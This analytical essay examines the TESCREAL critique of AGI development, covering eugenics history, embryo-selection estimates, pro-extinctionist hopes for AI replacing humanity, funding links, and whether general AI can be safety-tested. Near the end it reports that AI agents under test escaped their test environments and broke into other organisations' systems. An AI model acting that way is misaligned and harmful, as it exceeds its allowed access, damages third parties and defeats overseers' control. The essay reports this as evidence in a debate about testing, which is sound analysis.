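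The history of biology is a better example for him than Rawls. Riskin (2026), in *Eugenics and the Modern Synthesis, Part II*, describes Huxley as the personification of genetics, eugenics and the modern synthesis, the theory that joined Darwin's natural selection to the study of heredity. Paul has shown that most pioneers of human genetics were active eugenicists. If descent from eugenics were enough to discredit a project, it would discredit the test for cystic fibrosis and much of evolutionary biology.

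But the blogger understates the case he is attacking. He describes Huxley as merely the first person to use a word, when Huxley spent half a century promoting the idea behind it. Gebru and Torres also do not rely on ancestry alone. In the abstract that DAIR reproduces, they present today's prejudices as "a result" of AGI's eugenic roots. This is a causal claim, and it is not fallacious. If the people pursuing AGI inherited prejudices as well as ideas from eugenics, it is reasonable to look for those prejudices among them today.

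Someone making this argument has to show that people who build AGI hold these prejudices, and that the prejudices came from eugenics. Racism and snobbery about intelligence are also common in places that no eugenicist founded. If they are widespread among people who build AGI, that is bad whatever the cause. Huxley's opinions are not evidence that they are widespread now, so the ancestry is mainly a reason to look for them.

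### The evidence about attitudes

Much of the evidence concerns Bostrom. According to Globaia, leading figures ranked races by intelligence in messages to the Extropians' mailing list in 1996. In one of these messages Bostrom, then a student, wrote that black people probably had a lower average IQ than humanity in general, and used a racial slur to illustrate how most people would hear such a remark. In January 2023 he published an apology, calling the email disgusting and saying that it did not represent his views, then or now. He also wrote that he did not support eugenics as people commonly understand the term. But he took no position on whether genes contribute to differences in ability between groups, leaving that question to people who knew more about it, and many of his critics thought this was inadequate.

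The email is ugly, but it is one message from a student. A passage in Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks is more useful as evidence of continuity, because he published it as scholarship. He listed "dysgenic pressures" among dangers that included nuclear war, reasoning that if intellectually accomplished people have fewer children than others, humanity might slowly become less intelligent and more fertile. The Eugenics Society discussed almost the same fear throughout the 1920s and 1930s, about the higher birth rate of the lower classes. The eugenicists used it to argue for sterilising people, but Bostrom largely dismissed it, saying that measured IQ had been rising and that evolution is too slow for the problem to matter before other developments overtake it.

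Torres also points out that several leading longtermists have cited Charles Murray with approval. Murray co-wrote *The Bell Curve* (1994), a book about intelligence and social class that many scholars regard as scientific racism. Torres cites *Should the Baby Live?* (1985) as an example of contempt towards disabled people. In it, Peter Singer and Helga Kuhse defend ending the lives of some severely disabled newborns. Singer's argument is about the interests of the child and the family, not the quality of the population. It is therefore not eugenics in Galton's sense, though many disabled people find it just as threatening.

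Torres told the Truthdig audience that once you start looking for such views, "they show up everywhere", and that their first article in the series had listed some of the most shocking. But a list of shocking remarks is weak evidence of how common such views are. To show that an attitude is widespread, one needs to know how many people could have expressed it but did not, and perhaps how often it appears in other groups, such as lawyers or economists. Quotations from leaders still carry extra weight, because leaders choose whom to hire and what to fund.

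For that reason the strongest piece of evidence may be a scoring system. The Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's main organisations, tested a measure called PELTIV of people's expected value to the long-term future. Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, reported that a person with an IQ of 100 would lose points and that only IQs above 120 earned any. The scheme also gave low value to people working on poverty or climate change and the highest value to those working on AI. It ranked people partly by IQ, and it came from an institution rather than a student on a mailing list. But it was a trial, and its purpose was to decide whom the movement should cultivate, not who should have children.

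An interest in measuring intelligence does not by itself make someone a eugenicist. As *The limits of machine intelligence* (2019) points out, eugenicists used early intelligence tests to oppress minorities, and employers and psychologists still use such tests. Wanting a machine that can do most kinds of mental work does not imply a belief that some people are worth more than others. The evidence shows that some influential people in these circles held views the old eugenicists would have recognised, but not that most people building AGI hold them.

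### Improvement by force and by choice

The shared aim is easier to establish. Dunér compares a 1935 passage by the eugenicist Herbert Brewer with a 2003 passage by Bostrom. Brewer suggested that parents who used a chosen sperm donor would feel a deeper bond with the child because it would embody their ideals. Bostrom speculated that some parents might find it easier to love a child whom genetic enhancement had made bright, beautiful, healthy and happy. Both men wanted people to take charge of human heredity.

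Transhumanists reply that the difference lies in who decides. Simon Young, for instance, denies that transhumanism has anything to do with a tyrannical breeding programme, and describes it as a belief in people's freedom to improve their own lives and their children's. This is a large moral difference, because the teenagers whom Utah sterilised lost something that belonged to them, and a couple who choose among their own embryos do nothing comparable to anybody. But it does not settle whether the word "eugenics" applies, since a good deal of what eugenicists themselves proposed was also voluntary. Huxley was already complaining in the 1920s that talk of "eugenic policemen" was a travesty of what he wanted.

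What matters more is whether force was the only thing wrong with the old eugenics. Embryo selection is a good test, because Carl Shulman and Bostrom estimated its effects in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014). IQ scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, which is a variance of 225. Suppose that the genetic variants one could select for account for half of that variance, and that the embryos of one couple show half as much genetic variation as the population. The variance among the embryos is then

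225 × ½ × ½ = 56.25

and the standard deviation is the square root of this, or 7.5 points. The best of ten random draws from a bell curve lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so choosing the best of ten embryos would gain about 1.54 × 7.5 = 11.5 points. On the same assumptions, choosing the better of two gains about 4 points and the best of a hundred about 19.

These are upper limits, because they require a genetic test that captures all the relevant variation. The gain is proportional to the square root of the share captured, so a test that captured a tenth of the variation would yield under 4 points from ten embryos. Shulman and Bostrom also consider turning cells from the selected embryos into eggs and sperm, then selecting among the new embryos. Five rounds of choosing the best of ten might then add as much as 65 points. This would combine the methods of Gebru and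 Torres's two waves, since it would be selective breeding over several generations, as Galton's followers proposed, but carried out in a laboratory without anyone growing up in between.

Critics respond to the appeal to choice by pointing to the combined effect of parents' choices. If only rich families could afford to select the best of ten embryos, and the upper limit were achievable, their children would on average score about three quarters of a standard deviation higher than they otherwise would have. Selection could widen the gap between rich and poor even if nobody believed the rich were superior or stopped poor people from having children. Parents would also tend to choose traits that schools and employers already reward. In a society that prefers pale skin, a free market in embryos might well produce paler children.

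A defender can say that governments could fix unequal access by paying for everyone's screening, as they do with vaccines, and that expensive schools also widen gaps, yet nobody calls them eugenics. This is a fair reply about money, but it does less to address the concern about disabled people. Free screening would leave fewer of them, and perhaps less patience with parents who declined it, so the pressure to screen might grow as access improved. How serious this would be depends on what parents choose and how others treat those who choose differently. Letting parents choose removes the worst wrong of the old eugenics, but it leaves in place a shared judgement about which kinds of people it is better to have.

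### When the aim is replacement

All of this concerns children, and a company that trains a large AI model does not alter anyone's genes, so the pursuit of AGI could share the aims of eugenics only in some wider sense. Torres (2025) proposes one in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*. The people Torres calls "digital eugenicists" want to do away with biology altogether, either by uploading human minds to computers or by creating independent AIs to take our place.

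Torres begins with the investor Peter Thiel, who hesitated before saying yes when the columnist Ross Douthat asked whether the human race should endure. Thiel is not a digital eugenicist by this definition, since he told Douthat that he would rather keep his body. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, comes closer because he has signed up with a company that hopes to preserve his brain for uploading. Torres argues that the upload would not be Altman. A computer could run two copies of the same mind, one in France and one in China. They could not both be Altman, because one person cannot be in two places, or be both alive and dead if one copy were deleted.

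The argument shows that two copies cannot both be the original person, but it leaves open whether a single upload could be. Some philosophers think a person can survive as a copy only if there is no rival copy. But if Torres is right, people who upload themselves hoping to live forever would die and leave imitations behind, and uploading everyone would be a form of extinction.

Supporters of the version with independent AIs don't claim that anyone survives. Torres says that this version has become wildly popular in Silicon Valley. The evidence includes the computer scientist Jaron Lanier's statement that he meets many people in AI who think it would be good to wipe out humanity. It also includes a 2025 symposium, "Worthy Successor: AI and the Future After Humankind", held in a San Francisco mansion. This evidence shows that some people with influence hold the view, but not how popular it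 is.

Calling the wish to replace humanity with machines "eugenics" is partly justified. Someone who ranks beings by intelligence and concludes that the lower should make way for the higher is reasoning much as the harsher eugenicists did. But eugenics aimed to improve a human stock through its descendants, whereas replacement by machines would end that stock. Eugenics also sorted people into those who should have children and those who should not, but someone who wants machines to replace all of us makes no such distinction.

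Torres had already used a more exact word in *Human Extinction*, "pro-extinctionist", which fits such people at least where our species is concerned. The most obvious objection to the proposal is that eight billion people have not agreed to it, and that objection would be just as strong if the proposal had no connection to eugenics.

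## Are the seven movements one bundle, and does it drive the building of AGI?

Gebru and Torres put people who hope AI will replace humanity in the same bundle as people who hope it will make them immortal, though the two groups seem to want very different things. They think the bundle is a central reason companies are trying to build AGI.

In their paper, Gebru and Torres say the seven movements have a common ancestry and overlapping memberships, expect advanced technology to end in either paradise or catastrophe, and have members who hold the discriminatory attitudes of the early eugenicists. They also say the movements have great influence in the technology industry, where sympathetic billionaires have given tens of billions of dollars. Influence is a weak reason to group movements together, since two unrelated movements can both be powerful, and nobody has measured how common the discriminatory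 attitudes are. The case for a single bundle therefore depends mainly on the overlapping memberships and the shared expectation of paradise or catastrophe.

There is good evidence that the movements overlap. In *Skeptical of the TESCREAL Acronym?*, Torres (2026) points out that Eliezer Yudkowsky and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the two most influential singularitarians, both took part in the Extropian movement, and that an Extropian coined the word "singularitarian". The rationalists later gathered around Yudkowsky, who also hired the cosmist Ben Goertzel to work at his Singularity Institute. Bostrom's institute at Oxford shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism. In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres compares the movements to towns that have grown into one another until nobody can find the borders.

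The same donors also appear repeatedly. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* lists more than $1.6 million from Peter Thiel to the Singularity Institute, his early investment in DeepMind, and his part in the $1 billion that he, Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others pledged to OpenAI in 2015. Open Philanthropy, a large effective altruist funder, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Globaia files a $5.16 million grant under Musk's company xAI, but the money went to the Center for AI Safety, a separate organisation whose director advises xAI. That connection should count for much less than an investment by a founder.

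Shared offices and donors show that these people form a community, but not how much they agree. Torres argues that they do agree by describing an imaginary party in Silicon Valley, where guests debate whether to upload their minds, whether to slow AI down, and whether a superintelligence should have human values. Torres concludes that their views are "relatively small variations" on one vision, in which conscious posthuman beings spread through the universe. Yet one guest thinks people who want to stay as they are should be allowed to live in peace, while another would accept a superintelligence slaughtering everyone. It is surprising that Torres, a historian of human extinction, treats this difference as small.

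### Premises, beliefs and thought experiments

Brennan accepts that the label refers to something real. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research and the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delay will lead to deaths, but both assume that human minds are not unique and that our descendants can and should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who disagree about nearly everything except that voters should choose their leaders. Outsiders need the shared assumptions explained because the people arguing rarely mention them.

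Brennan objects that Torres treats everyone who joins these arguments as though they held the whole set of beliefs. An effective altruist may well fear advanced AI without wanting to become posthuman. In their TESCREAL FAQ, Torres denies lumping everyone together and says that effective altruists who work only on global poverty or animal welfare do not count as TESCREALists. This clarification helps, but it does not address Brennan's example of an effective altruist who does worry about AI.

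Part of the problem is that Torres has used more than one definition. Early in the Truthdig article, a TESCREAList is someone who endorses most or all of the seven ideologies, but later it is anyone "linked to more than one" of them. An effective altruist who joins a rationalist reading group meets the second definition but may not meet the first. A newcomer to effective altruism in Washington, commenting on Brennan's essay, said that Torres's description did not fit the people they knew, but admitted they seldom met anyone who worked on AI safety.

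Brennan also accuses Torres of reading thought experiments as plans. Yudkowsky once argued that torturing one person for 50 years would be better than an unimaginably large number of people each getting a speck in the eye. No one will ever face that choice. Philosophers often discuss repugnant cases to find out where their principles fail, and Brennan cites research by Joshua Rust and Eric Schwitzgebel suggesting that ethicists mostly ignore their own conclusions in their daily lives. Effective altruists are unusual in acting on some of theirs, and Brennan admits that this is where the danger lies.

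Torres has a better example than the specks. In *Time* magazine, Yudkowsky supported military strikes on data centres to stop AGI, even at the risk of nuclear war. When someone asked him how many people could be allowed to die to prevent AGI, he answered that there should be enough survivors to breed and feed themselves, because then "there's still a chance of reaching the stars someday". Brennan replies that governments have weighed the risk of nuclear war against other aims since 1945, and that the moratorium on AI research which Torres supports would also need some threat of force behind it. This is a fair defence of the treaty Yudkowsky proposed, but a weaker defence of his answer about survivors, which sets the limit on deaths by what space colonisation requires.

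### Who is left out, and who is left in

James Hughes, who directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and Eli Sennesh, a researcher at Vanderbilt University, attacked the label from the left in a 2023 essay, "Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL". They were still disputing it in 2025 on Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?* They share some of Gebru and Torres's criticisms of the technology elite, but they say that the label hides the progressive wing of each of the seven philosophies, and that joining such different views into one sinister network is how conspiracy theorists think. Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, which another commenter on Brennan's essay brought up, are a good example of this progressive wing. Banks, a socialist, imagined a society without racial or gender hierarchy in which benevolent AIs govern and people routinely modify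 their genes.

The charge of "conspiracy theory" seems too strong, because most of the links Gebru and Torres describe are public and their argument does not depend on secret meetings. Torres does sometimes invite the charge. In September 2026, they wrote of an apparently "coordinated effort" among "TESCREAL folks" to publicise a resignation from Anthropic. The point about progressive wings is stronger. Torres now describes the core of the bundle as a *libertarian* version of transhumanism, which answers Hughes and Sennesh by excluding them, but also means that the T in the acronym stands for something narrower than transhumanism.

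Cosmism, the C in TESCREAL, is also a questionable inclusion. According to Kris Yotam's wiki, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, has said that he has "never in my life met a cosmist". Gebru told the Truthdig audience that she did not know what cosmism was until she and Torres were working on the paper. Torres replies that cosmism is almost the same as longtermism without the explicit ethical theory, and that Goertzel matters because he popularised the term "AGI". Torres keeps Extropianism for a similar reason, while conceding that it is mostly defunct. So at least two of the movements are included to explain where the ideas came from, and readers should not assume that they have many members today.

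Some AI researchers who are wary of AGI warn that its critics, including Gebru and Torres, risk treating ideas about it as more uniform than they are. The definitions collected by Globaia support this. OpenAI's charter describes autonomous systems that outperform people "at most economically valuable work", whereas Goertzel and his co-editor wanted a program with its own thoughts, worries and feelings. A company could build the first kind of system without any interest in building the second.

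The philosopher Seth Lazar (2026) calls Gebru and Torres's account polemical and says it omits other strands of AI's history. One such strand is the ambition of the researchers who proposed the first workshop on artificial intelligence in 1955. They hoped for machines capable of the most advanced human thought, more than thirty years before the first Extropians. Torres can reply that they are explaining how Silicon Valley came to think as it does, not writing a history of AI. But if scientists wanted such machines before the bundle existed, it is harder to say that the bundle is why companies are building them.

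### Did these ideas cause the race?

Torres has made the causal claim in weaker and stronger forms. In the DAIR paper, Torres and Gebru say the ideologies drive the race even though many people working on AGI do not hold them. In the Truthdig article, Torres grants that Microsoft and Google want profit, but calls the bundle the other, equally integral part of the explanation. The strongest version is in the encyclopedia entry *TESCREAL*, where Torres writes that the race "emerged to fulfill the cosmic mission of realizing utopia".

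The founders of AI companies might have started the same companies without believing in such a mission, so their belief alone doesn't show that it drove them. Better evidence would be that people pursued AGI when other work would have paid more, or gave up large profits because their beliefs required it. If people with no connection to the movements pursued AGI just as hard, that would count against the claim that the movements drive the building of AGI.

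DeepMind is probably the best example for Torres's argument. When Demis Hassabis, Mustafa Suleyman and Shane Legg founded it in 2010, AGI was not an obvious way to get rich. Gebru recalls that people who talked about superintelligence were then on the fringe, and that many in the field laughed at Musk's warnings. Legg had worked for Goertzel and suggested the term "AGI" to him. Hassabis won Thiel's investment at Thiel's California mansion after the Singularity Summit, which Yudkowsky, Kurzweil and Thiel had set up. The movements brought the founders and an investor together when few others were interested. But Thiel is a venture capitalist, whose business is to bet on unlikely companies, and scientific curiosity would explain the founders' choice about as well as a wish for utopia.

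Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) influenced Musk, who called AGI the biggest existential threat and then helped found OpenAI to build it. Gebru sees a pattern in which Musk and others panic when a rival seems to be ahead, warn of apocalypse, and start their own laboratory. If she is right, fear of AGI has sped up its development as much as the hope of paradise has. But rivalry with Google would produce the same behaviour, so we cannot separate the two motives by looking at Musk's actions alone.

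Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, is another documented case. Torres says that he was an early effective altruist and that Kurzweil and Yudkowsky inspired him to work on AI. Anthropic raised $704 million within a year of its founding, by Globaia's account, and $500 million of that came from the companies of Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist who was later convicted of fraud. These links are good evidence that the movements shaped Anthropic. They do not show that Amodei would otherwise have stayed out of AI, or that Bankman-Fried cared more about the cause than about the return on his shares. They also do not show that the race would be slower without Anthropic, since Google and OpenAI were already in it.

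The balance of motives probably changed after OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022 and it gained 100 million users in two months. Microsoft's investment in OpenAI reached a reported $10 billion the following year, which is 20 times what Bankman-Fried's companies put into Anthropic and more than 300 times Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI. The prospect of profit can explain why a software company would spend that much on such a product, and fear of falling behind a rival can explain why a government would support AI development, without any theory about posthumans.

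The science also came largely from outside the bundle. Gebru told the Truthdig audience that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the neural networks behind today's systems, had not belonged to the bundle, and that their field merged with it through companies such as DeepMind and OpenAI. The Chinese company DeepSeek has named AGI as its goal since it began in 2023, and it is not known to have been influenced by the Extropians. Torres could reply, perhaps correctly, that latecomers like DeepSeek joined a race others had started.

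On this evidence, the movements contributed a goal and some crucial early money, and may have brought the race forward by several years, but they do not seem necessary to keep it going. If profit and rivalry would now sustain the race, critics could not stop it even by persuading every longtermist to give up longtermism, though Torres suggests in the encyclopedia entry that understanding the ideologies is crucial to stopping it.

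### Can anyone test a system meant to do everything?

Gebru and Torres also make an argument against building AGI that does not depend on eugenics or on anyone's motives. In the paper's abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reproduces, they say that engineers can use standard methods to evaluate a system with a specific application, but that nobody can properly test an undefined system like AGI for safety.

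The reasoning is that safety depends on use. A ladder that is safe for changing a light bulb is not safe as a bridge. To test a program that translates hospital letters, engineers collect real letters, decide which mistakes would be dangerous, and count them. If they test *n* letters chosen at random and find no dangerous mistake, they can work out how bad the program might still be. A program that fails with probability *p* gets through all *n* tests with probability

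(1 − *p*)ⁿ

which drops to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*. After 3,000 clean tests, the engineers can be 95 per cent confident that the program fails less than once in a thousand letters.

This works only if the test cases resemble the real ones. The engineers of a general chatbot do not know what the real ones will be, because users keep finding new uses for it. And if each of ChatGPT's first 100 million users had asked one question, even a failure rate of one in a thousand would have meant 100,000 failures. Globaia gives the example of Galactica, a model that Meta advertised in 2022 for summarising papers, solving mathematics problems "and more". Users quickly got it to produce authoritative-sounding nonsense on subjects including eating crushed glass, and Meta withdrew the public demonstration after three days.

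The argument is persuasive against anyone who claims to have shown that a general system is safe for every purpose, but it is weaker as a reason never to build one. "AGI" may have no agreed definition, but people can examine any particular model. Testers can look for a specific danger, such as help with making a weapon, without listing every harmless use. A hospital can test a general model on its own letters before relying on it there. Ordinary computers have no single purpose either, and we manage their risks mostly by testing particular uses.

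By 2026, leading companies and outside evaluators were testing general models in roughly this way, looking for particular dangerous abilities and reviewing the results before release. The claim that such systems cannot be tested at all is therefore exaggerated. But in the same year, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that agents under test had got out of their test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. Some of the causes were ordinary human mistakes, such as an internet connection that should not have been there. A program that could only translate letters would not have broken into anything, even with that connection. Testers have to foresee more when a system can do more kinds of thing, and in these tests they failed to foresee some things that mattered.

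Gebru and Torres recommend that researchers build "well-defined, well-scoped systems" instead of AGI. Other AI researchers have reached a similar conclusion without relying on the history of eugenics or putting much emphasis on safety tests. They want the field to stop treating AGI as its main goal because researchers disagree about what it means, and so appear to share a purpose while pursuing different things. They would prefer several more specific goals that scientists could judge separately. Someone can accept this argument, or the one about safety tests, and still think that the acronym TESCREAL is a mistake.

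### The label in 2026

The label's meaning has widened as more people have adopted it. In *AI Safety, Explained*, Torres (2026) reproduces their September post describing TESCREAL as "just a name for the Silicon Valley worldview", and a TESCREAList as someone who accepts it. On this definition, a person can be a TESCREAList without having heard of any of the seven movements, so Habryka's objection no longer applies. But the definition also makes the causal claim less interesting, because if the Silicon Valley worldview is whatever the people building AGI there believe, they hold it by definition.

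Torres also says that nearly everyone in Silicon Valley is a transhumanist. A commenter on *Skeptical of the TESCREAL Acronym?* guessed that 5 to 10 per cent of adults there are transhumanists, and under 20 per cent of employees at technology companies. Neither cited a survey.

Other critics have their own names for much the same outlook, including the astrophysicist Adam Becker's "ideology of technological salvation" and Douglas Rushkoff's "The Mindset". Another commenter suggested "posthumanist", which makes the complaint clearer to newcomers, but Torres replied that academics already use the word for something quite different. Andreessen once put "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile, but most of the people it describes dislike it, and some regard it as a slur. Torres says that calling it a slur "isn't entirely inaccurate", since Torres and Gebru introduced the word for people they consider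 racist, sexist and dangerous.

Torres now applies the label to the field of AI safety as well. They argue that the field's founders counted any future without a posthuman utopia as an existential catastrophe, and so used "safe" AI to mean AI that delivered the utopia. Torres therefore calls the field's ultimate aims, "as traditionally conceived", broadly pro-extinctionist. This is a reasonable criticism of some of what Bostrom and Yudkowsky have written. It does not apply to everyone who has joined the field since, because a person can work on stopping an AI from killing people simply out of a wish that people not be killed.
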